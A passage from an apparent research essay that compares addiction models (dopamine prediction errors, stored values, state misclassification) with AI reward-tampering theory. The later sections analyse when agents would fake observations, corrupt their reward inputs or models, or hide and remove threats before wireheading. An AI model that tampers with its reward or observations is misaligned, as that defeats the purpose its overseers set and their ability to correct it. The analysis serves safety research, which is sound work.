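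Eight stimulations could be enough to create value. If each one produced a δ of 1 that nothing cancelled, and η were 0.1, the added cue's value would have reached 0.8. The other two experiments used more stimulations. One, with 14 rats per group, relied on the fact that if two neutral cues appear together too many times, rats respond less to the first cue after the second has come to mean food. Stimulation during 12 pairings reduced responding as much as 48 ordinary pairings did, whereas extra value should have increased it. In the last experiment, with six rats per group, a cue came before dopamine stimulation 280 times. The rats learned a difficult discrimination faster, but they still didn't press more for the cue.

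These results are a problem for both accounts of the drug, because if a burst of dopamine were R or δ, a cue that came before it should have gained V. They also show a second limit of blocking as a test. When blocking fails, the animal has learned something about the added cue, but the failure alone doesn't show that V has risen. Usypchuk and colleagues' stimulation might have strengthened the link between the added cue and the pellets without changing the cue's value. The stimulation would still be a false teaching signal in that case, but a different one from the signal in Redish's equation.

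Dopamine can give cues value in other circumstances. The rats in the first of these experiments later pressed a lever for stimulation of the same neurons, and Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge work in which a cue gained value after being paired many times with stimulation alone. Stimulation can also guide choices. In a task designed by Pan Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), mice kept adjusting their choices to obtain it.

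### Opioids and dopamine's response to cues

If a drug's value keeps growing, dopamine neurons should respond more and more strongly to a cue that predicts it. Lehmann, Miller and colleagues tested this with remifentanil, an opioid that wears off within minutes (*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, 2025). They recorded how the same neurons responded to a tone that predicted remifentanil, one that predicted sucrose and one that predicted nothing.

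In 21 dopamine neurons, responses to the remifentanil and sucrose tones did not differ significantly, although six rats from the experiment later worked harder for remifentanil than for sucrose. Neurons in the opioid-exposed rats fired faster at rest than neurons in rats that had never received an opioid, and responded more strongly to the sucrose tone, to sucrose itself and to a tone that predicted nothing. Neurons in both groups paused similarly when sucrose failed to come, so opioid use had not abolished negative prediction errors for natural rewards.

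A second experiment compared water with water plus remifentanil and recorded the neurons in sessions without the drug. Rats with a history of opioid use reacted more eagerly to the drug cue. Their neurons again responded more strongly to everything, including the cue for plain water. The neurons responded slightly more to the drug cue than to the water cue, but so did those of rats that had only ever received water and saline after that cue, so the drug can't explain the difference. The team always paired each outcome with the same sound, so the sounds might have hidden or created some differences.

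Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the drug does not act as a noncompensable error. They argue that they did not need to match the sizes of the two rewards, because a drug value that keeps growing should overtake the value of sucrose whatever the size of the dose. This is true only after enough doses. With Redish's numbers, the drug takes about 436 doses to become worth twice as much as a natural reward of the same size. Training sessions in the first experiment typically included 10 to 40 doses, so a clear gap could take 11 to 44 sessions to appear. As with blocking, the result is strong evidence against a large D and weaker evidence against a small one.

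This result isn't good evidence for the large-R account either. The rats valued water plus remifentanil more than water alone, so its cue should have produced a larger δ even if the drug was an ordinary reward. The responses were nearly equal, which is a problem for any model that treats the size of a dopamine burst as a direct measure of value. This may be partly because dopamine neurons adjust their responses to the range of rewards on offer, as Schultz found in monkeys.

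Lehmann and colleagues propose that opioids make dopamine neurons more excitable, which increases their response to every important cue in the place where the animal takes the drug. Other processes would then direct the extra motivation towards the drug. One rat that had taken plenty of remifentanil showed no special eagerness at the drug cue, and its neurons behaved like those of rats that had never had an opioid. This gives the explanation some support, but a single rat can't establish the link, and the team did not test whether the stronger responses cause the behaviour.

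They describe the change as a higher gain on expected future reward. If this means that the brain multiplies γV(next) by a constant greater than 1, the effect is the same as raising γ, and the rats should become more patient. That would be strange for a model of addiction, so the idea probably needs to be stated more exactly before anyone can test it against Redish's.

### What could explain the conflicts

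| Work | Source of extra dopamine | Task | Dopamine or drug behaved like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panlilio and colleagues | Cocaine | Learn which signals predict the drug | A reward, or an error with a small D |
| Marks and colleagues | Cocaine | Press for a dose that has shrunk | A reward |
| Steinberg and colleagues | Light, 20 pulses a second | Learn which signals predict sucrose | Either |
| Usypchuk and colleagues | Light, 20 pulses a second | Learn which signals predict pellets | An error |
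| Shizgal and colleagues | Light, 4 to 56 pulses a second | Work for the light | A reward |
| Millard and colleagues | Light, 20 or 50 pulses a second | Work for the light | A reward at 50 only |
| Sharpe and colleagues | Light, 20 pulses a second | Learn how cues go together | A teaching signal that adds no value |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Remifentanil | Respond to drug and non-drug cues | A general increase in responsiveness |

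The sharpest conflict is between Usypchuk and colleagues, who found that activating dopamine neurons acts as a prediction error, and Shizgal and colleagues, who found that it acts as something like a reward. Both activated neurons in the same part of the rat midbrain at 20 pulses a second, so the rate doesn't explain the difference, but the task might. Usypchuk and colleagues suggest that stimulation acts as an error when animals are learning what predicts what, and as a reward when they have to work for it.

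The best evidence for this idea comes from Sharpe and colleagues, whose rats gave no value to a cue that came before stimulation, though the same rats pressed a lever to obtain the stimulation directly. But the idea only describes the pattern and doesn't explain how the brain would treat the same burst differently in the two tasks. A useful next experiment would test one group of rats on both tasks at both 20 and 50 pulses a second.

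Drugs act for longer than the light in any of the light experiments. A light pulse train lasts a second or two and can coincide exactly with a pellet. In Lehmann and colleagues' rats, remifentanil began to affect the neurons about 10 seconds after the infusion and kept affecting them for up to two and a half minutes. If this extra dopamine acts as δ at all, δ stays positive through many successive states and would train the animal on whatever was around, including the cues for sucrose and water. This would fit the general increase that Lehmann and colleagues found better than it would fit a value that grows for the drug alone. Sharpe and colleagues also think duration matters, but expect long, poorly timed dopamine release to give excessive value to the cues and places around the drug.

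The clearest evidence for a false error comes from experiments that use light to make neurons fire, while the two cocaine experiments are evidence against one. A small D could be compatible with the blocking result, but it is harder to reconcile with the rats that pressed less for a smaller dose. On present evidence, it seems more likely than not that animals can learn to compensate for most of what cocaine adds to δ.

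## The drug as a change to stored values

A drug could produce drug-seeking by changing the stored values, V, even if it delivers an ordinary reward and doesn't directly alter the prediction error. It might overwrite or damage these values, or leave them intact but amplify their effect on behaviour at the moment of choice. Overwriting is the simpler fault, and ordinary learning repairs it.

### An inflated value corrects itself

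Suppose a state gives a reward of R = 1, nothing of value follows it, and a learner's V for that state has settled at 1. A drug then raises V to 6 once. On the next visit, the prediction error is δ = 1 − 6 = −5, and with a learning rate of η = 0.1, V falls to 5.5. Each visit removes a tenth of the remaining excess, so the excess after n visits is 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 0.5 on the 22nd visit.

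A false prediction error renews the excess in V at every dose. The table compares three learners that start with V 5 units too high: one with the single overwrite, one with Redish's rule at D = 0.5, and one with a drug that adds 0.5 directly to V at each dose while learning runs normally.

| Further doses | V overwritten once | 0.5 added to V at every dose | False error, D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
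| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 5 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 1.74 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 22 | 0.49 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 44 | 0.05 | 5 | 7.2 |

In the middle column, learning removes 0.5 from V at each dose and the drug puts it back. This learner behaves exactly like one whose drug brings R = 6, so its choices can't show whether the drug acts on V or on R, but its dopamine might. If dopamine carries δ, an expected dose should produce a deep pause when the drug keeps inflating V (δ = −5), no response when the drug is a large reward, and a burst when the drug creates a false error.

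According to Redish, Aragona and colleagues found in 2009 that dopamine surged at the cue in one part of the nucleus accumbens and at the drug in another. This counts somewhat against an inflated V, although a drug that raises dopamine chemically could hide the pause that an inflated V would produce.

For a fault in V to last without fresh doses, something must prevent the correction or bypass it.

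### A critic without values

In *Silencing the critics*, Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv (2008) propose that cocaine damages the critic, which stores V and uses it to compute δ. They start from recordings by Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues (2007), who tested 22 rats. One to three months earlier, repeated doses of cocaine had sensitised some of the rats, making them react more strongly to the drug. All the rats learned that responding to one odour brought sugar and responding to another brought bitter quinine. The experimenters then swapped the outcomes of the two odours.

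In untreated rats, neurons in the ventral striatum began to distinguish the odours before the rats responded accurately, while neurons in the dorsolateral striatum began to only as accuracy improved. This fits a critic in the ventral striatum that trains an actor in the dorsolateral striatum. In cocaine-treated rats, the ventral neurons as a group no longer distinguished the odours, and the dorsolateral neurons distinguished them slightly more strongly than in untreated rats. The treated rats still learned which odour to respond to, but they managed far fewer of the swaps.

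The simplest explanation is that the critic now gives every state the same value. The two values in the error then cancel (Takahashi and colleagues leave out the discount factor):

δ = R + V(next) − V(now) = R

So a fault in V can make δ noncompensable even though the drug doesn't act directly on δ. With no prediction to subtract, an expected reward trains the actor as strongly as a surprising one. If R = 1 and η = 0.1, a healthy critic's errors shrink, and the actor's preference for responding rises by no more than 1 in total. Without a working V, 100 rewards raise it by 10. If the odour then starts to bring quinine, worth −1, the healthy rat's preference reaches zero after 7 trials and the damaged rat's after 100. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the treated rats similarly failed to reverse because they had learned the original rule too well.

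This explanation predicts normal or even faster learning when a reward follows at once, as it did in the odour task. It predicts that learning will fail when a reward depends on a series of actions, because the early actions bring no immediate reward and the critic can't credit them with the later one. It also fits evidence that drug users and drug-treated animals are unusually sensitive to the delay and size of a reward.

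Takahashi and colleagues also consider a fault in δ itself. If the error signal were missing or meaningless, the critic would never learn what the odours were worth, which would explain the ventral recordings. But the actor, which seemed to be intact, learns from the same signal. Something else would have to train it, perhaps the system behind an animal's built-in tendency to approach signs of food and avoid signs of harm. One test would be a task in which the correct response goes against that tendency. Another would be to record the dopamine neurons, whose firing should track immediate rewards if only V has failed and carry no useful information if δ has failed. Takahashi and colleagues lean towards a damaged V, because drug-treated animals still learn.

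Later evidence makes a complete loss of V unlikely, at least during drug use. If all states had the same value, a cue would produce no δ. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes an experiment by Willuhn and colleagues, who measured dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Drug cues triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum almost from the start, and in the dorsolateral striatum after extensive training. The dorsolateral response did not develop if the experimenters had damaged the ventral striatum on the same side. This supports the idea that the critic trains the actor, but also suggests the critic was still working. Takahashi and colleagues call a complete loss of V a naive extreme, useful for seeing what partial damage might do.

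If the critic lost its values, blocking should also be disrupted for every reward, since δ would equal R for food as well as for drugs. Redish recounts a 2014 experiment in which Jaffe and colleagues found blocking with food in all their rats. Most also showed blocking with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. A false error specific to the drug explains this pattern better than a general loss of V does. The result also weakens the earlier evidence against false errors, because an experiment that finds blocking in most animals could miss a susceptible minority.

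The reversals seem more likely to have failed because learning couldn't overwrite a stored value than because the value had disappeared. Takahashi and colleagues note that removing the basolateral amygdala, which kept coding the old associations after the swap, restores normal reversal in cocaine-treated rats.

These proposals describe a learner that handles all rewards badly after taking cocaine, but none of them gives the drug itself a falsely high V. They therefore explain rigid and impulsive behaviour better than they explain a preference for cocaine.

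### Accurate values, amplified

In Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, the stored values are correct. The fault comes in when a cue calls them up. The cue's pull on behaviour depends both on what the animal has learned and on its current physical state, such as hunger or intoxication:

pull of the cue = κR + γV(next)

Here, R is the reward the animal has learned to associate directly with the cue. The gain κ is 1 when the animal is in the same state as during learning, and the pull then equals V. Sensitisation or a dose of a stimulant raises κ.

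The gain κ multiplies only the immediate reward, not the whole of V. If one cue leads to a second, which leads to sugar worth 1, the cues normally have a pull of 0.9 and 1 when γ = 0.9. Raising κ to 3 leaves the first at 0.9 and raises the second to 3. Zhang and colleagues used this sequence of cues with rats, some of which they had sensitised to amphetamine and then left for a month. They recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens. Sensitisation and a fresh dose of amphetamine each shifted the neurons' responses towards the second cue.

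The shift appeared the first time the rats met that cue in their new condition. A temporal-difference learner would shift only after tasting the sugar again and registering a prediction error. The test assumes that animals want the nearer cue more, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, though their rats did approach the sugar dish more often during that cue.

This puts the fault between V and the action. The drug still brings the reward the learner expects, so δ is zero and the learner makes no correction. In the example, the learner's stored value for the sugar is 1, but it acts as if the value were 3. Zhang and colleagues use this gap to explain why people may feel drawn to a drug they no longer expect to enjoy.

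In *Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations*, Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues (2023) object that an agent with a gain of 2 and a reward of 5 acts just like one with a reward of 10. This is true while the gain stays fixed, so the best evidence for κ comes from sudden changes. They also point out that the gain would magnify punishments, so a drug cue that came before a punishment should repel a user more than an ordinary cue would, but many users persist despite the harm.

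The model also doesn't account well for long searches for a drug. Multiplying the immediate reward by 3 has the same effect on choice as cutting every later reward to a third of its weight. This makes a drug within reach hard to resist, but it doesn't explain why someone would spend a day raising the money for it.

### After the drug stops

A learner corrects a stored value only when it revisits the state that value belongs to. A person who avoids the places and people connected with the drug for a year could therefore return with V still 5 units too high. So a relapse after long abstinence isn't in itself evidence against simple decay.

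Simple decay accounts less well for people who often encounter the old cues without taking the drug. An overwritten V fades at each encounter, just as a V raised by a false error does, and even a V of 50 would drop below 0.5 after 44 encounters.

Unequal learning could slow this down. Kalhan and colleagues propose that a history of large errors makes a learner give more weight to positive errors than to negative ones. In their formula, however, the weight never falls below 1, so an excess builds up faster than normal but still shrinks at least as fast as under the ordinary rule.

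*Dopamine Signaling in reward-related behaviors* notes that sensitisation to cocaine continues to increase after the last dose. A cue's effect on behaviour can also change within seconds. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues describe, amphetamine made rats press a lever harder for sugar during the roughly 30 seconds that a sugar cue was present, and the extra pressing stopped when the cue did. A slowly falling V would produce neither effect.

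A gain can explain both, since κ can stay high for months while cues come and go, and accurate experience never corrects it. It therefore explains sudden relapse better than decay does, but partly because the model leaves it free to vary. Kalhan and colleagues point out that Zhang's team doesn't specify what generates κ. Redish offers a different explanation, in which losses lead the learner to classify its situation as new and leave the old value unchanged.

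### Is a false value reward tampering?

In Everitt and colleagues' definitions, V is the learner's estimate of what the reward process will deliver, not part of that process. A false V reduces the reward the learner receives, as a false error does, so a reward maximiser would have no incentive to make V false.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues discuss a similar case, belief tampering, in which an agent might corrupt its own beliefs to expect more reward. They conclude that the agents they study have no incentive to do so. Such an agent judges each plan by its current beliefs, so it gains nothing by making its future self wrongly optimistic. But these agents plan with an explicit model of the world, and the paper notes in a footnote that the question may be subtler for agents without one. The temporal-difference learners in most addiction models don't have a world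 model.

Everitt and Hutter classify a corrupted value function as self-corruption. A raised κ also counts, because their main definition includes any change to the agent's policy that does not come through its observations. Self-corruption is a category of damage, though, and need not bring the agent any extra reward.

One could object that changing V changes the goal of a learner of this kind, since it has only V to indicate what is rewarding when it chooses. But the learner receives R after it has chosen, and R corrects a false V. The objection is much stronger when that correction fails, as it would with a missing δ or with Redish's floor, because a V that no reward could lower would work as a goal, whatever it had originally estimated.

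The objection is also stronger if we consider the actor alone. The actor never receives R and learns only from δ, which Takahashi and colleagues call a "surrogate reinforcement signal". If the actor is the agent, the critic is part of its reward process, and corrupting V looks like reward function tampering. Everitt and colleagues allow for this kind of shift in their 2019 version, where they accept that the part of a system that searches for good plans may exploit errors in the system's own world model, even though the system as a whole has no reason to.

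Even then, the actor gains less from an inflated V than one might expect. Without discounting, entering a state whose value is 5 too high adds 5 to δ, and leaving it takes 5 away. Over a whole sequence the values in between cancel:

total of δ = total of R + V(end) − V(start)

An actor that maximised this total would gain from a false V along the way only if V changed between entering and leaving the state, for example because a drug wore off. A simple actor responds to each δ separately, so it would still learn to enter the inflated state, at least until the critic corrected the value. For a drug user, it seems more natural to treat the actor and critic together as the agent, because the person has both and ends up with less reward.

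## The drug as a change to the state representation

A learner that misclassifies its situation uses the wrong value, even when its rewards, prediction errors and stored values are all correct. If it mistakes a street corner for a clinic, it uses the clinic's value, and the next prediction error (δ) updates that value instead of the street corner's.

Addiction researchers became interested in the state representation mainly because of relapse. Under the ordinary rule, each missing reward lowers V, so enough missed doses should erase it. In renewal experiments, they often don't. Rats learn to press a lever in one box, then stop pressing in a second box, where pressing no longer brings a reward. Back in the first box, they start pressing again. This happens with rewards of food pellets, heroin, cocaine and alcohol.

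### Missing rewards that create a new state

Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007), in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal*, argue that an animal must do more than unlearn when a reward stops. Their model combines ordinary temporal-difference learning, which assigns a value to each action in each state, with a process that sorts the cues the learner observes into states. When expected rewards repeatedly fail to arrive, the sorting process can create a new state. Later prediction errors then change the values in the new state and leave the old ones unchanged.

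Suppose a cue has a value of V = 1 for a drug user, who then encounters it 50 times in a clinic without getting the drug. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a learner with one state loses a tenth of the current V each time. A second learner creates a new state with a value of zero after five missing rewards.

| Point in time | One state: V | Two states: value in use | Two states: value kept for the old state |
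|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After 5 missing rewards | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| After 50 missing rewards | 0.005 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Back on the street corner | 0.005 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

By the end of treatment, the two learners look equally cured. On the street corner, the first would need nine more doses to bring V back to 0.59, while the second returns to that value as soon as it sees the cue. The second learner therefore avoids a weakness of Redish's 2004 model, in which a couple of dozen missed doses erased what had been learned over thousands of doses.

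Renewal is probably not a fault, though. The drug was unavailable in the clinic but is available on the street corner, so a learner with two states describes the world more accurately than a learner with one. Renewal also happens with food pellets, so the drug needn't disturb the process that sorts experiences into states. The harm comes from the high value that the old state preserves, which some other part of the learner must have assigned.

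In gambling, the new state is the mistake. The 2007 model allows a gambler to treat losses as belonging to a different situation from wins, so the losses never reduce the value of the winning situation. For example, suppose a machine costs 1 to play and pays 10 at random on one play in 20. In 100 plays with five wins, the gambler loses 50, so a learner with one state learns a value of −0.5 per play. If the gambler instead puts the five wins and 15 of the losses under "hot machine" and the other 80 losses under "cold machine", the hot plays average (5 × 9 − 15)/20 = 1.5 and the cold plays average −1.

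R was right on every play, and both averages are right for the plays they cover. But the gambler sorted the plays after seeing the results, and nothing visible beforehand distinguishes a hot machine from a cold one. On the next machine the gambler takes to be hot, the gambler expects 1.5 and gets −0.5 on average, an error of −2. An ordinary learner would soon correct this error, but the gambler may not, because after another run of losses the gambler just concludes that the machine was cold.

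The explanation doesn't require a drug, which helps it account for gambling but makes it less informative about what drugs corrupt. It also depends on how readily the learner creates new states. A learner can't show renewal if it never creates them, but if it creates one at every loss, it can't learn that anything has got worse. A drug that changed how readily the learner creates states would corrupt the state representation directly, but renewal alone is not evidence that any drug does this.

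### Ten vulnerabilities

By 2008 Redish's group had listed ten ways that decision-making can go wrong. In their account, decisions come from a deliberative system, which considers the outcomes of possible actions, and a habit system, which acts on stored values. Most of the ten failures correspond, sometimes roughly, to some part of a temporal-difference learner.

| Vulnerability | Nearest part of the learner |
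|---|---|
| Moving the body away from its set points | R |
| Changing the set points | R |
| Euphoria that acts like a reward | R |
| Overvaluation in the deliberative system | V, calculated by planning |
| Faulty search through actions and their outcomes | The learner's model of the world |
| Misclassified situations | State representation |
| Overvaluation in the habit system | V, through a false δ |
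| Wrong balance between the two systems | None |
| Discounting the future too steeply | γ |
| Changed learning rates | η |

The false error of the 2004 model is now one of ten vulnerabilities, three of which concern the reward. The group expected different drugs and different people to involve different vulnerabilities, each with its own symptoms.

In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) replied to commentators on the list. They agreed that Pavlovian learning, in which a cue triggers a built-in response such as approach, adds further vulnerabilities, and that social conditions can add more by changing the variables that enter a decision. They also said that more work was needed to find out whether the list helps to identify and treat groups of patients. That work matters because a list broad enough to fit almost any patient explains little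 until someone shows that its entries predict different symptoms or call for different treatments.

### A false error that changes beliefs

A drug has a more direct route to the state representation if false errors can change beliefs, and Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, argues that they can. Levy notes that getting an illegal drug may mean finding money, locating a dealer, driving there and then driving somewhere private. He doubts that an irresistible desire could carry anyone through such a long plan, especially as users adjust the plan to ordinary incentives. Yet the same people also put time and effort into avoiding the drug. Levy concludes that their judgement oscillates between believing that abstaining is best, all things considered, and believing that using is.

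The proposed mechanism relies on the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and tries to reduce the prediction error, either by acting on the world or by revising its model of the world. Levy borrows the philosopher Jakob Hohwy's account of delusions. In Capgras delusion, for example, a patient sees their spouse without the usual feeling of familiarity. The error is large and no action will remove it, so the brain adopts a model that fits, in which an impostor has replaced the spouse.

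Levy thinks that drug cues have a similar effect. A cue sets off a large dopamine response in someone who has decided to abstain. That response fits another model the person still has from the early days of use, in which the drug is worth taking. Adopting that model reduces the prediction error, and the person's judgement changes. After the dose, or away from the cues, other inputs again favour the model that supported abstaining.

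Levy calls the account speculative, and its weakest step is from δ to belief. In the addiction models δ concerns only reward, but Levy needs it to signal a mismatch between a model and the senses, which can occur with no reward at stake. As evidence that dopamine signals this too, Levy cites experiments in which volunteers played an allergist and learned which foods caused reactions. Surprising results increased activity in the right prefrontal cortex, which is only an indirect measure of dopamine. In patients with delusions, this region responded less than usual to surprising results and more than usual to expected ones.

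In Sharpe and colleagues' experiment, dopamine bursts helped rats learn which events followed which, without giving the cues value. This result supports the step better than any evidence Levy had in 2014. But what the rats learned was true, so the experiment doesn't show that extra dopamine makes an animal believe something false.

A persistent false error also fits Levy's argument less well than it first seems to. Levy accepts that a drug signals "better than expected" at every dose. But no prediction can cancel this noncompensable error, so adopting a new belief cannot reduce it. The false error also arrives with the dose, just before Levy expects the person to swing back towards abstaining. The oscillation therefore seems to depend on the error at the cue, which a large ordinary reward would also produce. At most, the false error contributes indirectly by inflating the value that the cue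 predicts.

Levy considers the rival view that dopamine creates motivation and isn't needed for learning, and replies that dopamine might still encode an error that arises elsewhere in the brain. This preserves the argument but weakens it, since the drug's effect on dopamine would then no longer explain where the error comes from.

The behavioural evidence is suggestive, but it also fits other explanations. Few of the thousands of American soldiers who returned from Vietnam addicted to heroin kept using it, and Levy attributes this to the absence of the old cues. The 2007 model predicts the same result, because home is a different state. Levy also relies on research into ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. In one experiment, people who had just exerted self-control chose tempting goods even when delivery was days away, which looks more like a changed judgement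 than an overpowering urge. But when 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the basic depletion effect in 2016, they found almost no effect.

A more direct test would be to ask users, before and during exposure to drug cues, whether taking the drug would be the best thing to do. Levy's account predicts that their answers will change. If people took the drug while insisting throughout that they shouldn't, that would be evidence against the account.

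### Two observers

In reward-input tampering, false information enters the reward function. Whether a fault in the state representation resembles this depends on who receives the false information. Everitt and colleagues allow the agent and its reward function to have separate observations of the same world:

agent: O^A(t) = O^A(S(t))

reward function: O^R(t) = O^R(S(t))

They then treat the two as identical to keep the formalism simple. For drugs it helps to keep them apart.

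| Case | What the agent observes | What the reward function observes | Like reward-input tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone drinks a soda and knows it contains saccharin | The truth, from the label | False signs of sugar | Yes |
| An agent tapes fake diamonds to a shared lens | Fakes | Fakes | Yes |
| A drink blurs vision but leaves reward alone | A false picture | The truth | No |
| A gambler sorts plays into hot and cold | The truth, misclassified | The truth | No |
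| A drug keeps δ above zero | The truth | The truth | No |

The gambler sees every payout correctly but then misjudges what kind of situation produced it. This error brings no extra reward, so a reward maximiser would have no reason to cause it.

If an agent and its reward function use the same observation, the agent loses useful information when it falsifies that observation. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner avoids this loss by falsifying only its reward, but their goal-seeking agent has no separate reward, so it has to falsify its observations.

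The goal-seeker will use the box on very little evidence that it exists. Each extra step halves the goal's value to this agent, so if the goal takes l steps to reach honestly and n steps to fake, the agent uses the box once it assigns a probability above 2^(n − l) to the box existing. For a goal that takes ten steps to reach and three to fake, the threshold is 1/128, or less than 1%. The reinforcement learner's threshold is never below one half.

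These thresholds assume that nothing can harm the agent while it can't see the world. When Ring and Orseau let the environment alter the agent's program, the goal-seeker faces a conflict between using the box and watching for danger. It might hide, remove threats or negotiate until it is safe and then use the box, or it might pursue the goal without the box. The reinforcement learner has no such conflict. In a simple case, it fixes its reward at 1, keeps watching the world, and behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.

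The loss of information has to be severe to deter tampering. Suppose a clear lens earns 1 per step and a lens covered in fakes earns 4, with γ = 0.9. Honest work is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the blinded agent has a chance p at each step of an accident that ends all further reward, tampering is worth

4/(1 − 0.9(1 − p))

This stays above 10 until p reaches one in three.

Ring and Orseau compare self-blinding agents with drug users. The result may be similar, but the reason seems different. The agents give up information because the false observations satisfy them. Alcohol dulls people's senses and judgement, but that probably isn't why most of them drink, and nicotine leaves smokers able to see and reason normally.

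### Rewards based on beliefs

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes basing an agent's reward on what the agent believes rather than on what its camera shows. Such an agent could share the camera with its reward function and still have no reason to cover the lens. The idea came from thinking about some dogs. Hibbard couldn't see them but was content, believing they were resting in the kitchen. A film about happy dogs wouldn't have had the same effect, because Hibbard would have known it was a film.

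The agent first infers a model of its environment from its whole history of actions and observations. It then calculates utility from the hidden states that the model considers likely:

utility = sum over hidden states z of P(z | history, model) × utility of z

If contented dogs are worth 1, unhappy dogs are worth 0, and the agent is 90% sure that the dogs are contented, its utility is 0.9. Playing itself a recording of contented dogs won't raise this figure, because its history includes starting the recording.

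Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but no general proof. The proposal is also difficult to put into practice because the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function must therefore describe its targets (by a person's name, address and photographs, for instance) and rely on something in the model matching the description.

Everitt and colleagues put the idea into their own framework by giving the reward function the agent's belief state, B, which summarises what the agent has inferred so far:

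R(t) = R(B(t); Θ^R)

In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the agent sees the real diamond before it tapes fakes to the lens, and it can remove them later. Keeping track of the real diamond therefore helps a model trained to predict future observations, and a reward function based on the model's beliefs can exclude the fakes.

Rewards then depend on the predictive model that forms the beliefs. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another might record it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would give 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other for the same belief. Would an agent want to change its model to exploit this? The answer depends on how it plans:

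- An agent that expects its later actions to follow its later model may have an instrumental goal to preserve the model it has now. It judges the future by its current beliefs, and a changed model could lead it to act badly by that standard.
- An agent that plans as if all its later actions will follow its current model can be designed to have no instrumental goal to influence the later model in either direction.

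Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions.

### When the drug changes the model

An intoxicating drug doesn't violate the privacy assumption, because that assumption limits how the model can affect the world, and the drug affects the model. The diagrams already include an arrow from the agent's action to its later model. A drug that also changed the reward function would violate the other assumption.

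But the results concern the agent's incentives, and they offer no protection once the model has changed. Suppose an agent takes the drug by accident, and its model now classifies rocks as diamonds. Two rocks lie in the goal area, and the intended reward is +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The camera lens is clean, so a reward function that correctly interpreted the camera image would give −2, but one based on the agent's beliefs gives +2. Belief-based rewards protect the agent from false observations by relying on accurate beliefs, so they do worse than ordinary rewards when the drug changes the beliefs directly.

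Everitt and colleagues say that a reward function can, in principle, interpret an agent's belief states if the agent has no reason to tamper with its model, because the relationship between the world and the agent's beliefs then stays stable. An intoxicant breaks that relationship whether or not the agent had a reason to take it.

Hibbard concedes that the approach needs an accurate model, but replies that an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures than wireheading. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. This reply is fair for random errors, but less convincing for an intoxicant that reliably makes things seem better than they are, because a belief-based reward function would reward those errors.

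The false beliefs might not last. A drink wears off, and further training on accurate observations should gradually correct the model, much as experience corrects an overwritten V. But if Levy is right that a false error can train beliefs, the drug would also corrupt this training, and the agent could keep its false beliefs for as long as it kept taking the drug.

Belief-based rewards would also change how the gambler's mistake affects reward. When reward comes from payouts, wrongly believing that a machine is hot loses the gambler money and adds no reward. If the reward function instead took as input the gambler's belief about being at a winning machine, the misclassification would itself raise R, and the fault in the state representation would also be a fault in the reward function's input.

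## Whether a planning agent would choose the drug

An agent can end up tampering with its reward by either of two routes. It may foresee that tampering will pay, and plan to do it. Or it may stumble on tampering, and ordinary learning then trains it to do the same again. Everitt and colleagues mostly describe the planned route, because their test for instrumental goals asks what would raise an agent's reward, whether or not the agent has ever tried it. Most addiction models describe the trained route. A simulated rat knows nothing about cocaine before its first dose, and everything that follows comes from updates to V. (Becker and Murphy's rational addict is the main exception.)

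Tomasik (2014) makes a similar distinction in an essay on wireheading. Simple learners can't work out how to fake their rewards, but they may find a way by accident, as animals do with drugs. A light-seeking robot, for instance, might press itself against a light bulb forever. An agent with a good model of the world could work out how to fake its rewards, but could also foresee what it would lose by doing so.

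Planned and accidental tampering need different protections. Removing the incentive to tamper stops an agent from planning it, but the agent could still discover it by accident. Keeping the drug out of reach prevents such accidents, but a capable planner may find a way to get it.

### What a planner would gain

Suppose a planner correctly predicts a drug's effects, including those on the planner's learning, and chooses actions to maximize total R. If a dose brings R = 5 and juice brings 1, the planner takes the drug as long as choosing it over juice otherwise reduces total R by less than 4. It doesn't need to try the drug first. Its choice is the same whether the drug changes the reward function or feeds it false information, because R is 5 either way.

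A drug that only falsifies δ leaves the learner worse off. Redish's learner, for example, gave up a reward of 2 for a reward of 1. Each dose also makes later choices worse. Once the learner values the two options equally, one more dose lowers its total reward over its next 1,000 choices by roughly another 0.3. A planner that could foresee this would refuse the drug even if taking it meant no immediate loss.

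The same is usually true of a drug that only inflates V. The exception is a planner that expects to choose badly later, because a false V might correct the mistake. Someone who always undervalues exercise, for example, could gain from a pill that made the gym seem better than it is. The planner would then want the false value because it led to real reward.

A drug that only makes the planner misclassify its situation brings no reward either, unless the reward function depends on the planner's beliefs. So a planner that maximises R has a reason to seek a drug that raises R, but normally has no reason to seek one that acts only on another part of the learner.

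### Judging the future by the present reward function

A planner can also be built to turn down some drugs that raise R. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. Schmidhuber had the agent judge every future it imagined by the reward function it has now. At time k, the two kinds of agent add up different rewards:

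standard: R(S(k+1); Θ(k+1)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k+2)) + …

current-reward-function: R(S(k+1); Θ(k)) + R(S(k+2); Θ(k)) + …

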